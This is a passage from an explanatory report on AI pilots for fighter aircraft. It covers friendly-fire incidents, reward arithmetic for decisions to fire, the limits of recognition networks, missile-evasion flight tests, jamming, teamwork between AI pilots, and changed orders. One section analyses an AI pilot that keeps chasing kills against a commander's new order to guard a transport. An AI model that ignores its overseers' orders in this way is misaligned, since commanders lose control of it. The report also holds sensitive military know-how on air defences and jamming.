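The Board concludes that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the actual war. An AI pilot trained only against enemies would have the same problem when most of the aircraft around it were friendly.

Hawley traces the mistakes to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified contacts, but updates did not fully fix the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. The crews learned drills in a culture that emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Hawley's team recommended that soldiers make the final decision to fire and that the Army develop more expert crews. The Board wanted training to include confusing situations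 with surprises.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed its target after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

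Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles that night, sooner than the crew expected. Several sources of information were failing at once. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* draws on the Navy's investigation to list them:

- The ship's IFF system had broken down intermittently during the deployment, and the crew on duty did not know that it was not working.
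- Link 16, the data link that should have carried the jets' positions, had dropped out repeatedly.
- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its own helicopter could land.
- The radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had come on duty while the jets were returning and that nobody had told them about the IFF fault. Air Force Times adds that people on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. If so, a silent contact near the carrier could only be an enemy or a neutral. This false belief made every other piece of evidence about the Super Hornets look more threatening.

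The investigation still held the ship's captain responsible, because the available information as a whole did not justify firing. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but for almost five minutes the officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not order a cease-fire. The cruiser's crew and the carrier's air wing had also practiced little together, since the cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

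The Navy's short summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the mistake to poor joint training, weak cohesion and crew members who did not challenge the decision forcefully enough. It does not mention the IFF or data-link failures. A computer connected to the same equipment would also have lacked the jets' replies, so the summary alone could mislead a reader into thinking that a calmer decision-maker would have solved the problem.

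### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences without naming a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists four F-15Es destroyed in March and April, including these three.

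TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's sources said at least one F/A-18 was involved. An unconfirmed video appears to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E in a clear sky, which would mean the pilot fired within visual range.

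The Kuwaitis had good reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) adds that Iranian aircraft were a real threat, since a Qatari fighter had reportedly shot down two Iranian Su-24s. It also suggests that the American crews were probably less watchful because they believed they were in friendly airspace.

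Investigators were examining whether the F-15Es' IFF systems worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets' planned routes, and whether the two sides could communicate, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem*, a Czech report based partly on the Wall Street Journal. Jamming and the large number of radar signals may also have interfered.

A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that one such mistake was conceivable, but not two, let alone three. That reasoning is sound if the Kuwaiti pilot identified each aircraft separately. But if a ground controller had already described the group as hostile, one wrong belief could explain all three shots. The former pilot considered this kind of error too, and found even that close to implausible. Some commentators have asked whether the Kuwaiti pilot fired on purpose. Without an official account of what the Kuwaiti pilot knew, the case is weak evidence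 for any particular cause.

### The F-16 near Hormuz, December 2026

An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and a drone boat rescued its pilot. As of 6 December, investigators had not established the cause. IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) reports that they were considering friendly fire, hostile fire and mechanical failure.

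One theory is that a second F-16 aimed at an Iranian cruise missile but locked on to the first F-16, which may have been chasing the same missile. La Jornada Net's *EE.UU. investiga si derribó su propio caza F-16 cerca de Irán* attributes this to an official who spoke to the New York Times. The evidence for friendly fire is that US intelligence detected no flashes on the ground and that intercepted messages suggested Iranian officials did not know who had hit the jet. But World Israel News' *'WSJ': US probing whether friendly fire downed F-16 near Hormuz* (2026) notes that the Washington Post quoted an official who considered an Iranian surface-to-air missile likely.

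Iran's accounts also conflicted. Its military command blamed another American F-16, while the news agency Mehr first credited Iranian air defences and then withdrew the story, according to Fakti.bg's *Friendly Fire Investigated in F-16 Crash Near Hormuz* (2026). General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said it was "premature to confirm anything".

An unnamed US official said that friendly-fire near misses were common in the strait. Fighters there have to fly close to drones and missiles to shoot them down, so a friendly aircraft can be very near the target. If the official is right, the known losses are a small fraction of the mistakes.

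### Simulators that label the enemy

Most AI pilots never have to tell friend from foe in training. In the AlphaDogfight Trials the other aircraft was always the enemy, and in BVR Sim the simulator chose the target. Adding friendly aircraft to the simulation would be easy, but designers would also have to decide how bad it is to shoot one down.

Suppose that destroying an enemy earns a reward of 1, destroying a friend costs *L*, and holding fire earns nothing. If the chance that the contact is friendly is *p*, firing earns on average

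(1 − *p*) − *p* × *L*

which is positive only if *p* is below 1 / (1 + *L*). If *L* is 20, the policy should fire only when the chance of a friend is below about 5%. A silent contact in the first example has a 28% chance of being friendly, so the policy should hold fire and look for more evidence.

Holding fire can also be dangerous. If letting an enemy through counts as a loss of 10, firing at the same silent contact loses 4.8 on average and holding fire loses 7.2, so firing becomes the better choice. A cruiser under missile attack is in roughly this position, while a fighter on patrol with room to retreat can usually wait. Engineers can't measure these values by testing, so commanders have to set them.

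In a simulator where every contact is hostile, *p* is always zero and the first formula gives 1 for any *L*. Even a huge penalty for shooting a friend would not affect the policy, because there are no friends to shoot. The simulator would need friendly aircraft, including some that fall silent, and some of those would have to fall silent together for a shared reason. A policy trained only with independent failures could learn that two silent aircraft flying together are almost certainly enemies, which would have been wrong over Iraq in 1994.

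### Recognising aircraft by machine

An AI pilot could recognise the type of aircraft instead of relying on replies. A typical recognition network scores each type it was trained to recognise, then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The probabilities always add up to 100%, even if the aircraft is none of those types.

If a network trained to recognize only the F-15, the MiG-29 and the Su-24 gives an unfamiliar aircraft scores of 1, 3 and 0, those scores translate to an 84% probability that it is a MiG-29. Designers can add an "unknown" answer for contacts unlike anything in the training data. But Hein and colleagues proved that common networks can assign high confidence to inputs far from their training data, so simply rejecting low-confidence answers may fail to catch the most unfamiliar aircraft.

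Familiar aircraft are also hard to tell apart at a distance. The F-15E and the MiG-29 both have two engines and two tail fins, and their wingspans are similar, at about 13 metres for the F-15E and 11.4 metres for the MiG-29. Seen head on, an F-15E at 23 kilometres looks about as wide as a MiG-29 at 20 kilometres. A program with only an infrared image therefore needs an accurate distance to tell them apart by size, but a single infrared sensor measures distance poorly. Cloud and haze also make the image less clear.

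The infrared detection programs that lost accuracy in 2025 when trained on fewer images only had to find a small target, which is easier than identifying its type. A human check may not prevent misidentification. When van Hamersveld's drone chased the wrong object, its operators made the same mistake because they relied on the same camera.

These experiments did not measure how often a program mistakes one fighter for another in combat. Patriot provides some evidence from war, but its decades-old software sorted contacts into broad classes such as aircraft and missile. A modern network may do much better. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, lists better combat identification and Mode 5 IFF among the aims of a later Patriot update.

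Even perfect recognition of aircraft types would not show which side an aircraft is on, because different countries fly the same types. Iran bought American F-4s and F-14s before its 1979 revolution, and both Kuwait and the US Navy fly versions of the F/A-18.

### Stress and repeated errors

Supporters of machine identification can point to the Gettysburg. A program does not get tired or frightened, and it can keep a known equipment fault on record when the shift changes. It could have kept a list of every jet that had taken off and not yet landed, and acted on a cease-fire call within a second. Because an uncrewed fighter has no one aboard to protect, it can also fly closer for a better look, or wait, when a human pilot might shoot in self-defence.

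Each of these advantages depends on design. The program needs an input for the state of the IFF system, a reliable list of friendly aircraft and a working radio. On the Gettysburg, a machine could have helped with the information that was available but unused, though not with replies that never arrived. Waiting is also less attractive if the contact may be a missile heading for a ship.

The opposing argument is that every copy of a program may make the same mistake. Human pilots differ in experience and caution, so one may hold fire where another shoots, but identical networks with the same inputs will make the same choice. If that choice is wrong for an unusual type of contact, every aircraft that meets it will make the same mistake, perhaps before anyone can send out a correction.

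The Patriot and Gettysburg cases partly support this. Patriot's weakness in classifying contacts was in its software, so it was not limited to one careless crew. After the Gettysburg incident, a Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". The officer did not say how many of the more than 30 American warships in the fighting had the fault, and crews elsewhere may have noticed it or had better luck.

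Shared software is easier to fix because one correction can reach the whole fleet. The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system on these ships. But someone has to recognise a fault and act on it before it can be fixed quickly. The Army knew from its tests that Patriot misclassified contacts, yet the problem was still there in 2003.

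People often draw stronger conclusions than this from the human record. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* (2026) connects the loss of the F-15Es with the debate over fully automated weapons. But if the press reports are right, a human pilot fired the missiles, so the case is not evidence that an AI pilot would have done better or worse.

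Inquiries also examine failures and seldom count the contacts that crews identified correctly. The causes they find are useful, but they don't give an error rate for human pilots to compare with a machine's. Even the 2003 figures cover Patriot's software and crews together, though they do suggest how much testing a replacement would need. To show with 95% confidence that a system shoots down fewer than one in 450,000 of the friendly aircraft it encounters, testers would need about 1.35 million independent encounters without a mistake. A simulator could run that many, but its friendly aircraft would fail to reply only for reasons engineers had programmed.

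## Air defences, jamming and teammates: trials and wartime experience

The Patriot batteries in Iraq hit friendly aircraft by mistake, but pilots also have to survive enemy batteries. A fight near enemy batteries differs from a duel because the pilot may face several threats at once, some of which no sensor has found yet, and has to come out with enough speed, height and fuel to get home.

### A threat made of many parts

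*Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), by the British defence institute RUSI, describes how Russia's air defence network operates. Long-wavelength radars search a wide area and give rough positions. Shorter-wavelength radars then track a chosen target precisely. A command vehicle assigns a launcher, and the missile follows guidance from the ground, its own sensor, or both in turn.

Because the radars and launchers in an air defence system share data, a launcher can keep its own radar off, follow an aircraft using tracks from radars further back, and switch its radar on only when the aircraft is well within range. Until then, an AI pilot's observations may be the same as they would be over undefended ground. The simulated aircraft in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* flew into a missile zone in much the same way.

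Flying low gives some protection, since radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away beneath them. Over flat ground, a radar can detect an aircraft out to about

4.1 × (√radar height + √aircraft height)

kilometres, with both heights in metres. A radar 10 metres above the ground could detect an aircraft at 10,000 metres from about 420 kilometres away, but one at 250 feet (76 metres) from only 49. Ukrainian pilots learned to stay below 250 feet, and RUSI reports that only low flying was survivable within 80 kilometres of the front.

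Even so, Russia shot down one Ukrainian aircraft at a range of 150 kilometres while the aircraft was flying below 50 feet. The formula puts a ground radar's range at about 29 kilometres for an aircraft at that height, so the tracking probably came from an airborne radar or from the missile's own sensor. An AI pilot trained in a simulator where each missile site has only its own radar would learn that such a flight is safe.

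Low flight also leaves little room to manoeuvre. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft that enters a dive of only 10 degrees at 250 feet hits the ground in under two seconds. Higher up, a pilot can turn hard to make the missile keep changing course, which slows it and may make it fall short, although turning away from one launcher can bring the aircraft closer to another.

Every escape also uses fuel. Suppose a fighter has 2,000 kilograms left and needs 1,200 to reach its base. If each escape at full power burns 300 kilograms, it can make two and still get back. Training a policy on one missile at a time, with a reward for surviving it, does not reward saving fuel for the next.

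### HAVE REMY: a real aircraft and a simulated missile

Researchers have trained missile-evasion policies in simulation for years. *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025) lists several, including one that takes control as soon as the aircraft detects a surface-to-air missile. HAVE REMY tried this idea in a real jet, the X-62A. Most public information about HAVE REMY comes from its developer, Lockheed Martin, in *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) and in briefings by company executives. Aerospace America also interviewed two Air Force officers who took part.

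Lockheed trained the AI pilots on billions of simulated missions. According to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, a switch to graphics processors let it run that many overnight. The simulations were simple and used domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings between runs. Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that the team hoped the real aircraft's behaviour would fall somewhere within the range of variations.

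Lockheed developed dozens of AI pilots this way. The best moved up through more detailed simulators, and students at the Test Pilot School sat in a simulator cockpit to watch the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. At least five AI pilots then controlled the X-62A during about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off manually, chose an AI pilot and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The AI pilot flew until it dodged the simulated missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit.

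Lockheed counts more than 100 test points, roughly 17 per flight. The AI pilots pulled just under 6 g while staying above a minimum speed. An ordinary F-16 can pull 9 g, so the tests did not cover the hardest escape turns a fighter could make.

The crews found most of the manoeuvres familiar, such as weaving, or rolling upside down and pulling. Once, an AI pilot turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, which left the crew floating out of their seats. Human pilots usually avoid this because the body tolerates much less g in that direction. That limit doesn't apply to an uncrewed aircraft, so the manoeuvre may have been a good one, but it may also have exploited an error in the simulated missile. Nobody outside the project can tell which without data on the missile's path.

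HAVE REMY also included a monitor that compared each AI pilot's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. Lockheed has not described how the monitor works or published its scores. The monitor may resemble the replays that Ferede and colleagues made of their drone flights. Lockheed says that it could recreate the real behaviour in simulation, and that engineers could write and test an update within hours.

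### What a simulated missile can test

The flights tested whether a real F-16 rolls, turns and loses speed like the simulated one the AI pilot trained on. The test was demanding because an escape uses hard manoeuvres in quick succession. Wang, another officer and a Lockheed manager said the AI pilot's skills had carried over from simulation.

The missile, however, was simulated during the flights as well as in training, so comparing flight with simulation can't reveal an error that both contain. If both simulated missiles turned more slowly than a real one, the AI pilot would escape as easily in flight as in the simulator, and the monitor would show excellent agreement.

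Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the AI detected the missile but describes the warning as simulated too, so no sensor had to find a real missile against the ground. A real warning can come late or not at all. If a missile closes at 1,000 metres per second and the sensor first detects it 15 kilometres away, the pilot has 15 seconds to react, and the missile gets a kilometre closer with each second of delay.

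The Aviationist points out that evading a missile involves jamming, chaff to decoy radar-guided missiles and flares to decoy heat-seeking ones, as well as manoeuvring. The published accounts of HAVE REMY describe only manoeuvres.

Each run also ended with the missile, so the flights did not test what an AI pilot does next. After dodging a missile, it may be low, slow and heading towards another missile battery. Van Hamersveld and colleagues found that behaviour beyond the point where a simulation ends can matter. Their simulated chases stopped when the drone reached its target, but in real flight the drone passed straight through the artificial target and, in several runs, turned aggressively to find it again.

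Lockheed has not published how many of the missiles the AI pilots escaped, so there is no published survival rate from HAVE REMY, even against simulated missiles. The participants told Aerospace America that this was not the aim, and that escape was impossible in some scenarios. That is reasonable for a test of whether training carries over to a real aircraft.

### What jamming takes away

Air defences also include jammers, which transmit radio signals to drown out the ones an aircraft needs. Three losses matter most to an AI pilot.

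The first is satellite position. Navigation signals are very weak by the time they arrive, so a jammer can easily overpower them, and a spoofer can replace them with false ones. An aircraft can continue on its motion sensors, but their errors build up. A constant error of *a* in measured acceleration becomes a position error of about

½ × *a* × *t*²

after *t* seconds. With an *a* of 0.001 metres per second squared, this is about 180 metres after ten minutes. In a dogfight the error hardly matters, because what counts is where the opponent is relative to the aircraft. It matters more for staying inside a safe corridor, or for two teammates who send each other their positions.

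Jamming can also cut the data link. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a jammer with 100 times the power of a teammate's transmitter can match the teammate's signal from ten times as far away. Directional antennas and coding make the link harder to jam, but an aircraft may still lose the link for seconds or minutes.

Jamming degrades radar tracks. A radar's signal travels to the target and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, while the jamming signal travels only one way and weakens with the square. If the distance to a jamming target doubles, the echo becomes 16 times weaker and the jamming only 4 times weaker. Jamming therefore affects beyond-visual-range combat more than dogfights. It may also make the radar report false targets or wrong distances, which can mislead a policy more than detecting nothing would.

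An enemy can exploit the way an aircraft responds to jamming. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer describes Russian drones that turn back to the last place where they had a good signal. The officer's unit switches its jammer on and off, so the drone repeatedly turns back and comes forward until it runs out of fuel. A neural network with fixed weights is also predictable, so an enemy who learned how an AI pilot reacts to a lost link could use that reaction against it.

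Designers respond to jamming by making drones less dependent on radio. Ukraine's military intelligence found that a recent Russian Geran-4 can navigate by comparing camera images of the ground with stored ones. This method still works when satellite navigation is jammed, but presumably not when cloud hides the ground.

### How far the drone war carries over to jets

The war in Ukraine provides by far the most data on uncrewed aircraft against air defences. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended Russian target, about ten arrive, according to RUSI. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* counts 5,131 Russian drones launched that month and 886 hits, or about 17%.

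Ukrainian officials also credit jamming with a large share of the losses. The head of electronic warfare for the Ground Forces said jamming neutralises more than half of Russian aerial targets, as reported in *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems*. The General Staff says Ukraine shot down nearly 60% of Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drones over three months, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. Both figures are the defender's own, and they cannot be added together because they cover different targets and a jammed drone may also be shot down.

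None of these percentages is a good estimate for an AI-piloted fighter. Most long-range drones follow a planned route or an operator's commands and do not fight. They are also slow. A Shahed-type drone flying at roughly 180 kilometres per hour takes 33 minutes to cross 100 kilometres of defended ground, while a fighter flying at 900 takes less than seven.

Speed seems to help drones get past air defences. *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* reports that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and that Ukraine began shooting down fewer drones after the jet-powered ones appeared. But the article attributes the drop to Ukraine's failure to anticipate them, so surprise may have mattered as much as speed.

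A fighter also has to come back. Suppose an aircraft has a 90% chance of surviving each crossing of a defended area. A one-way drone crosses once, so 90% of them arrive. A fighter that flies ten missions crosses 20 times, and its chance of surviving them all is

0.9²⁰

or about 12%. A loss rate that is excellent for cheap drones would destroy a fighter force within weeks. Ukraine's crewed jets are a closer comparison, and RUSI reports that Russian air defences have left them dependent on weapons they can launch from a distance.

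The finding that carries over best is that defenders learn quickly. According to Ukrainian data cited by RUSI, close to 70% of Ukraine's guided rockets hit their targets in 2022. The share fell to around 30% in 2023 and 2024 and was often close to 8% in 2025. A simulator that perfectly matched the defences of 2022 would often have overstated the hit rate almost ninefold in 2025. A model of enemy air defences therefore needs continual updates, unlike a model of an F-16's drag, which stays nearly the same from year to year. Much of the data for those updates comes from losses.

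### Habits that only partners share

When jamming cuts the data link, each teammate has to predict what the others will do. Policies that trained together can do this well because they have learned the same habits, but those habits can cause trouble with a new partner.

Suppose two fighters meet two enemies flying side by side. One pair of AI pilots may learn that the leader attacks the enemy on the left, and another pair that the leader attacks the one on the right. Both conventions work equally well, but if a leader from one pair flies with a wingman from the other, both attack the same enemy and leave the second one free. If a fight involves five such choices, each with two equally good options, two teams that trained separately agree on all five in only one in 32 (2⁵) cases.

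*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes this as the usual result of self-play. Researchers use cross-play to detect the problem. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) lists the tests in order of difficulty: partners from the same training run, partners from separate runs of the same method, and partners from different methods. Researchers also run tests with real humans or with programs that imitate human players.

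Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only a few hints. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) recounts that programs that score well together in Hanabi fail with partners that trained separately. *The Convention Gap* (2026) adds that success between programs does not necessarily predict success with humans. Other-Play, a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions, produced better partners for humans than self-play did.

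Training with many different partners may not be enough to solve this problem. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested programs in Overcooked, a game in which players cook together in a shared kitchen. Programs trained in a single kitchen by five methods, including some designed to provide varied partners, failed in 100 unfamiliar kitchens. The best results came from varying both the partners and the kitchens. For an AI pilot, this would mean practising with many kinds of wingmen in many kinds of missions.

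Another option is to train with difficult partners. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) chose the mix of training partners that was hardest for the program being trained. In cooking tasks, this made the program more robust than self-play did. These tasks are much simpler than air combat, but air combat researchers often train their teams in the same way that causes the trouble in these games.

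### Teams of AI pilots in simulation

Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams with two types of aircraft. Aircraft of the same type are exact copies that share one policy for fighting and one for escaping, and a separate commander policy chooses between the two. Sharing policies speeds up training and makes the aircraft predictable to the commander. The simulated world is flat, and every aircraft has perfect information.

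*DRG-MAPPO* covers two-against-two fights beyond visual range and reports a peak win rate of 87%. The two teammates trained together, so the result doesn't show how either would perform with a wingman from another developer. This matters in practice because two companies are writing AI pilots for the CCA programme. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) reports better win rates than earlier methods, but leaves the move to real aircraft for future work.

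Losing a teammate seems easier to train for than meeting an unfamiliar one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026), five simulated drones collect data, and each may drop out permanently at every step with a set probability. The paper trains policies either with teams of different sizes or with dropouts. In the tests, changing the dropout rate made little difference to how often a policy succeeded or how long it took, even at a rate that removed all but one drone after the first step.

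But a drone that drops out in this simulator disappears, whereas a real fighter that loses its data link is still in the air. Its teammates could collide with it or mistake it for an enemy, and it may still be attacking a target they think no one is attacking.

Two experiments cut communication between teammates. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), four simulated robots had to reach their goals without colliding. They still succeeded with communication off 75% of the time, although they had never trained with lost messages. They made a new short-term plan every few steps, so one missed message did little harm. With communication off 95% of the time, performance dropped, and in one example only one robot reached its goal.

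*UC-PSRO* tested swarms against an active enemy. Policies trained with broken links succeeded in 35% of missions when all links worked and in 62% when three quarters of the messages were missing. Policies with ordinary training succeeded in 23% to 35% of missions at all levels of message loss. It is odd that losing messages helped, but perhaps the first group had trained with broken links so often that working ones were unfamiliar. Although it led to more losses, a simple rule that always steered towards the objective succeeded almost every time, so the mission may not have required much teamwork.

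### Several aircraft in real flight

There is less evidence from live flights. In an air combat exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two uncrewed XQ-58A jets, according to AFRL's *Air Force Advances Human-Machine Teaming With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2025). Humans directed the four uncrewed jets, so the exercise doesn't show that AI pilots can coordinate with one another. Shield AI has since said that its Hivemind software enabled CCAs to work as a team. That claim is more relevant, but it doesn't include a measure of how well they did so.

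The VENOM F-16s may eventually provide that measure. Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* quotes DARPA's new programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, as calling the step from one aircraft to several the "planned evolution".

### Starsage: software that directs human pilots

Human pilots avoid many of these problems by agreeing on conventions in advance, such as standard phrases that let a pilot understand a controller they have never met. In August 2025 the US Air Force and Navy tested whether software could take the controller's place. Fox News reports that Starsage, a program from the company Raft, directed pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s during a joint exercise.

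Air battle managers normally watch radar and other data from the ground and tell pilots where to fly. In the test, pilots checked in with Starsage, which compared their reports with the day's orders and a simulated sensor feed. It then announced that enough aircraft had arrived for the mission to begin. When the pilots later asked about threats, it described a single group of five enemy aircraft. A human battle manager monitored every scenario, and pilots could ask to speak to a human.

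The test showed that the program could hold this kind of exchange with pilots in real aircraft. The enemy aircraft came from a simulated feed, which made it a much easier test of judgement than a real feed, which could contain false tracks, gaps and friendly aircraft that have stopped replying. Raft says Starsage had earlier tracked live aircraft over Link 16 with near-perfect accuracy, but those aircraft were reporting their own positions, which an enemy would not do.

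The account of the August test also comes largely from Raft, whose chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, said decisions that had taken minutes now took seconds. Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) relies on the Fox report, so it is not independent confirmation. Neither article gives an error rate or a comparison with human battle managers.

Mishra also claimed that the technology would have prevented the collision between an airliner and an Army Black Hawk near Washington in January 2025. But Fox News notes that investigators found the helicopter's crew never heard the instruction to pass behind the airliner, because another transmission had blocked it. A faster or more accurate controller would have had to get its message through on the same radio.

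## Changed orders: trials with human commanders

The human pilots who took directions from Starsage knew the purpose of their mission, so they could understand a new instruction. Unless its designers have prepared it for new orders, an AI pilot keeps pursuing the goal it was trained for, even when everything else matches its simulator.

### The same fight with a different goal

Suppose an AI pilot is flying near a friendly transport aircraft when an enemy fighter appears. The pilot can chase the fighter or stay with the transport. In training, it earned +1 for a kill and −1 for being shot down. A commander now orders it to protect the transport, and losing the transport counts as −5. The probabilities in the table are invented.

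| | Chase the enemy | Stay with the transport |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a kill | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of being shot down | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of losing the transport | 30% | 2% |
| Average score under the old orders | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Average score under the new orders | −1.00 | −0.05 |

Under the old orders, chasing scores 0.60 − 0.10, or 0.50. The new orders subtract 5 × 0.30, which lowers the score to −1.00. They subtract only 5 × 0.02 from the score for staying, so staying becomes the better choice. A policy that keeps chasing scores 0.95 lower per encounter on average. Staying would still be better with a smaller penalty for losing the transport, as long as it was more than 0.45 / 0.28, or about 1.6 kills.

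The probabilities are the same under both sets of orders, so a more accurate simulator would not help. A monitor like the one in HAVE REMY would not help either, because it would show perfect agreement between flight and simulation while the AI pilot chased the enemy and left the transport alone.

Researchers use rewards like the one in this example. In their simulated team fights, Selmonaj and colleagues gave the policy that chose tactics +1 for each kill and −1 for each aircraft lost, plus further rewards for tactics that suited the situation.

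### Making the goal an input

A goal-conditioned policy receives a description of what it should achieve along with its observations:

action = policy(observation, goal)

During training, the simulator sets a different goal for each fight and calculates the reward to match. In the example, the goal could be a number *w*, the penalty for losing the transport. If training covers values of *w* from 0 to 10, the policy can learn to chase when *w* is below 1.6 and to stay when it is higher. A commander could then change the AI pilot's behaviour in flight by changing one number, without retraining.

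*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) applies this idea to computer games in which players run an economy and fight at the same time. Each command covers the economy (4 options), the mix of units (6), the military posture (4) and the workers (2), which gives 192 possible commands. The program checks each command against a deadline and records a success, a timeout or a failure. Repeating a command does not reset its deadline. A similar check in an aircraft could warn a commander that the AI pilot had not carried out an order in time.

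Orders that change during a fight make training harder. These 192 commands allow 36,672 (192 × 191) switches from one to another, and a policy trained with one command per fight would have practised none of them. An AI pilot ordered mid-fight to protect the transport may already be 40 kilometres away and short of fuel, a worse starting point than any it would meet if it had the order from the beginning.

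The inputs also limit what a commander can ask for. Suppose an enemy pilot wants to surrender and the commander orders the AI pilot to escort the enemy aircraft to a friendly base. No value of *w* corresponds to that order. The AI pilot would either shoot down the aircraft or avoid it, because enemy aircraft were only targets or threats in its training fights.

### Menus and planners

Designers can also train a separate policy for each task and let a human choose from a menu. A "protect the transport" button would handle the first example. Engineers can test each item, and pilots can learn what to expect from it. But somebody has to think of each item before the flight, and real orders often don't match any single item, such as an order to stay with the transport unless an enemy comes within 20 kilometres.

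A planner is a program that chooses from the menu in place of a human. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the planner chooses one of three trained behaviours for each aircraft, based on observations of that aircraft, its two closest opponents and its nearest teammate. The planner's reward depends on kills and a penalty for certain events. It does not receive orders, so after a change of mission it would keep choosing whatever leads to kills. Selmonaj and colleagues' planner likewise works only with policies trained beforehand. Engineers could retrain a planner without retraining the policies below it, which saves time between missions but does not help an aircraft already in the air.

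### Orders in plain language

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, could let commanders give orders in ordinary words. Feng, Snoussi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments*, trained a language model to turn written commands into code that flies a simulated drone. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) describes a system that flies several kinds of drone in response to plain-language requests. The paper points out that the drones must also obey aviation rules, such as the US ban on flying over crowds, which a person making a request may not think to mention. A military order such as "Intercept that aircraft" similarly leaves out most of the rules of engagement.

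A language model can combine familiar tasks in new ways. It could turn "stay with the transport until it lands, then look for the missing drone" into an escort followed by a search. But if no policy exists for a task, the model has to build the task from simpler manoeuvres or reject the order. It may also misinterpret the order, and the policies below it will then competently carry out the wrong task.

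*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) is probably the closest thing to a test of orders outside the menu, because most of its language models had no special training for the missions. In 600 simulated missions, ten models took turns either flying four drones themselves or commanding four copies of a robotics model that did the flying. Every model without special training succeeded more often as a commander than as a pilot.

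Speed was part of the reason, because the commander only had to revise the plan while the faster robotics model flew the drones. This let the drones make 29 moves a minute together. The AlphaDogfight simulator allowed 3,000 control decisions a minute for one aircraft, so a language model commanding a fighter would still need a fast policy to fly it.

The success rates also overstate how well the models understood their missions. In missions that depended on working out a sum, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 had 16 successes between them, and each time the correct sum appeared in the commander's orders before the drones arrived. Under the other commanders, drones often reached the right place by chance. Similarly, in an air combat test, an AI pilot that is still chasing kills will appear to be guarding the transport if the enemy stays close to it. A useful test therefore needs situations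 in which the old and new orders call for different actions. No published air combat experiment appears to have run such a test with an order that the AI pilot had never trained on.

### F-22 pilots in command

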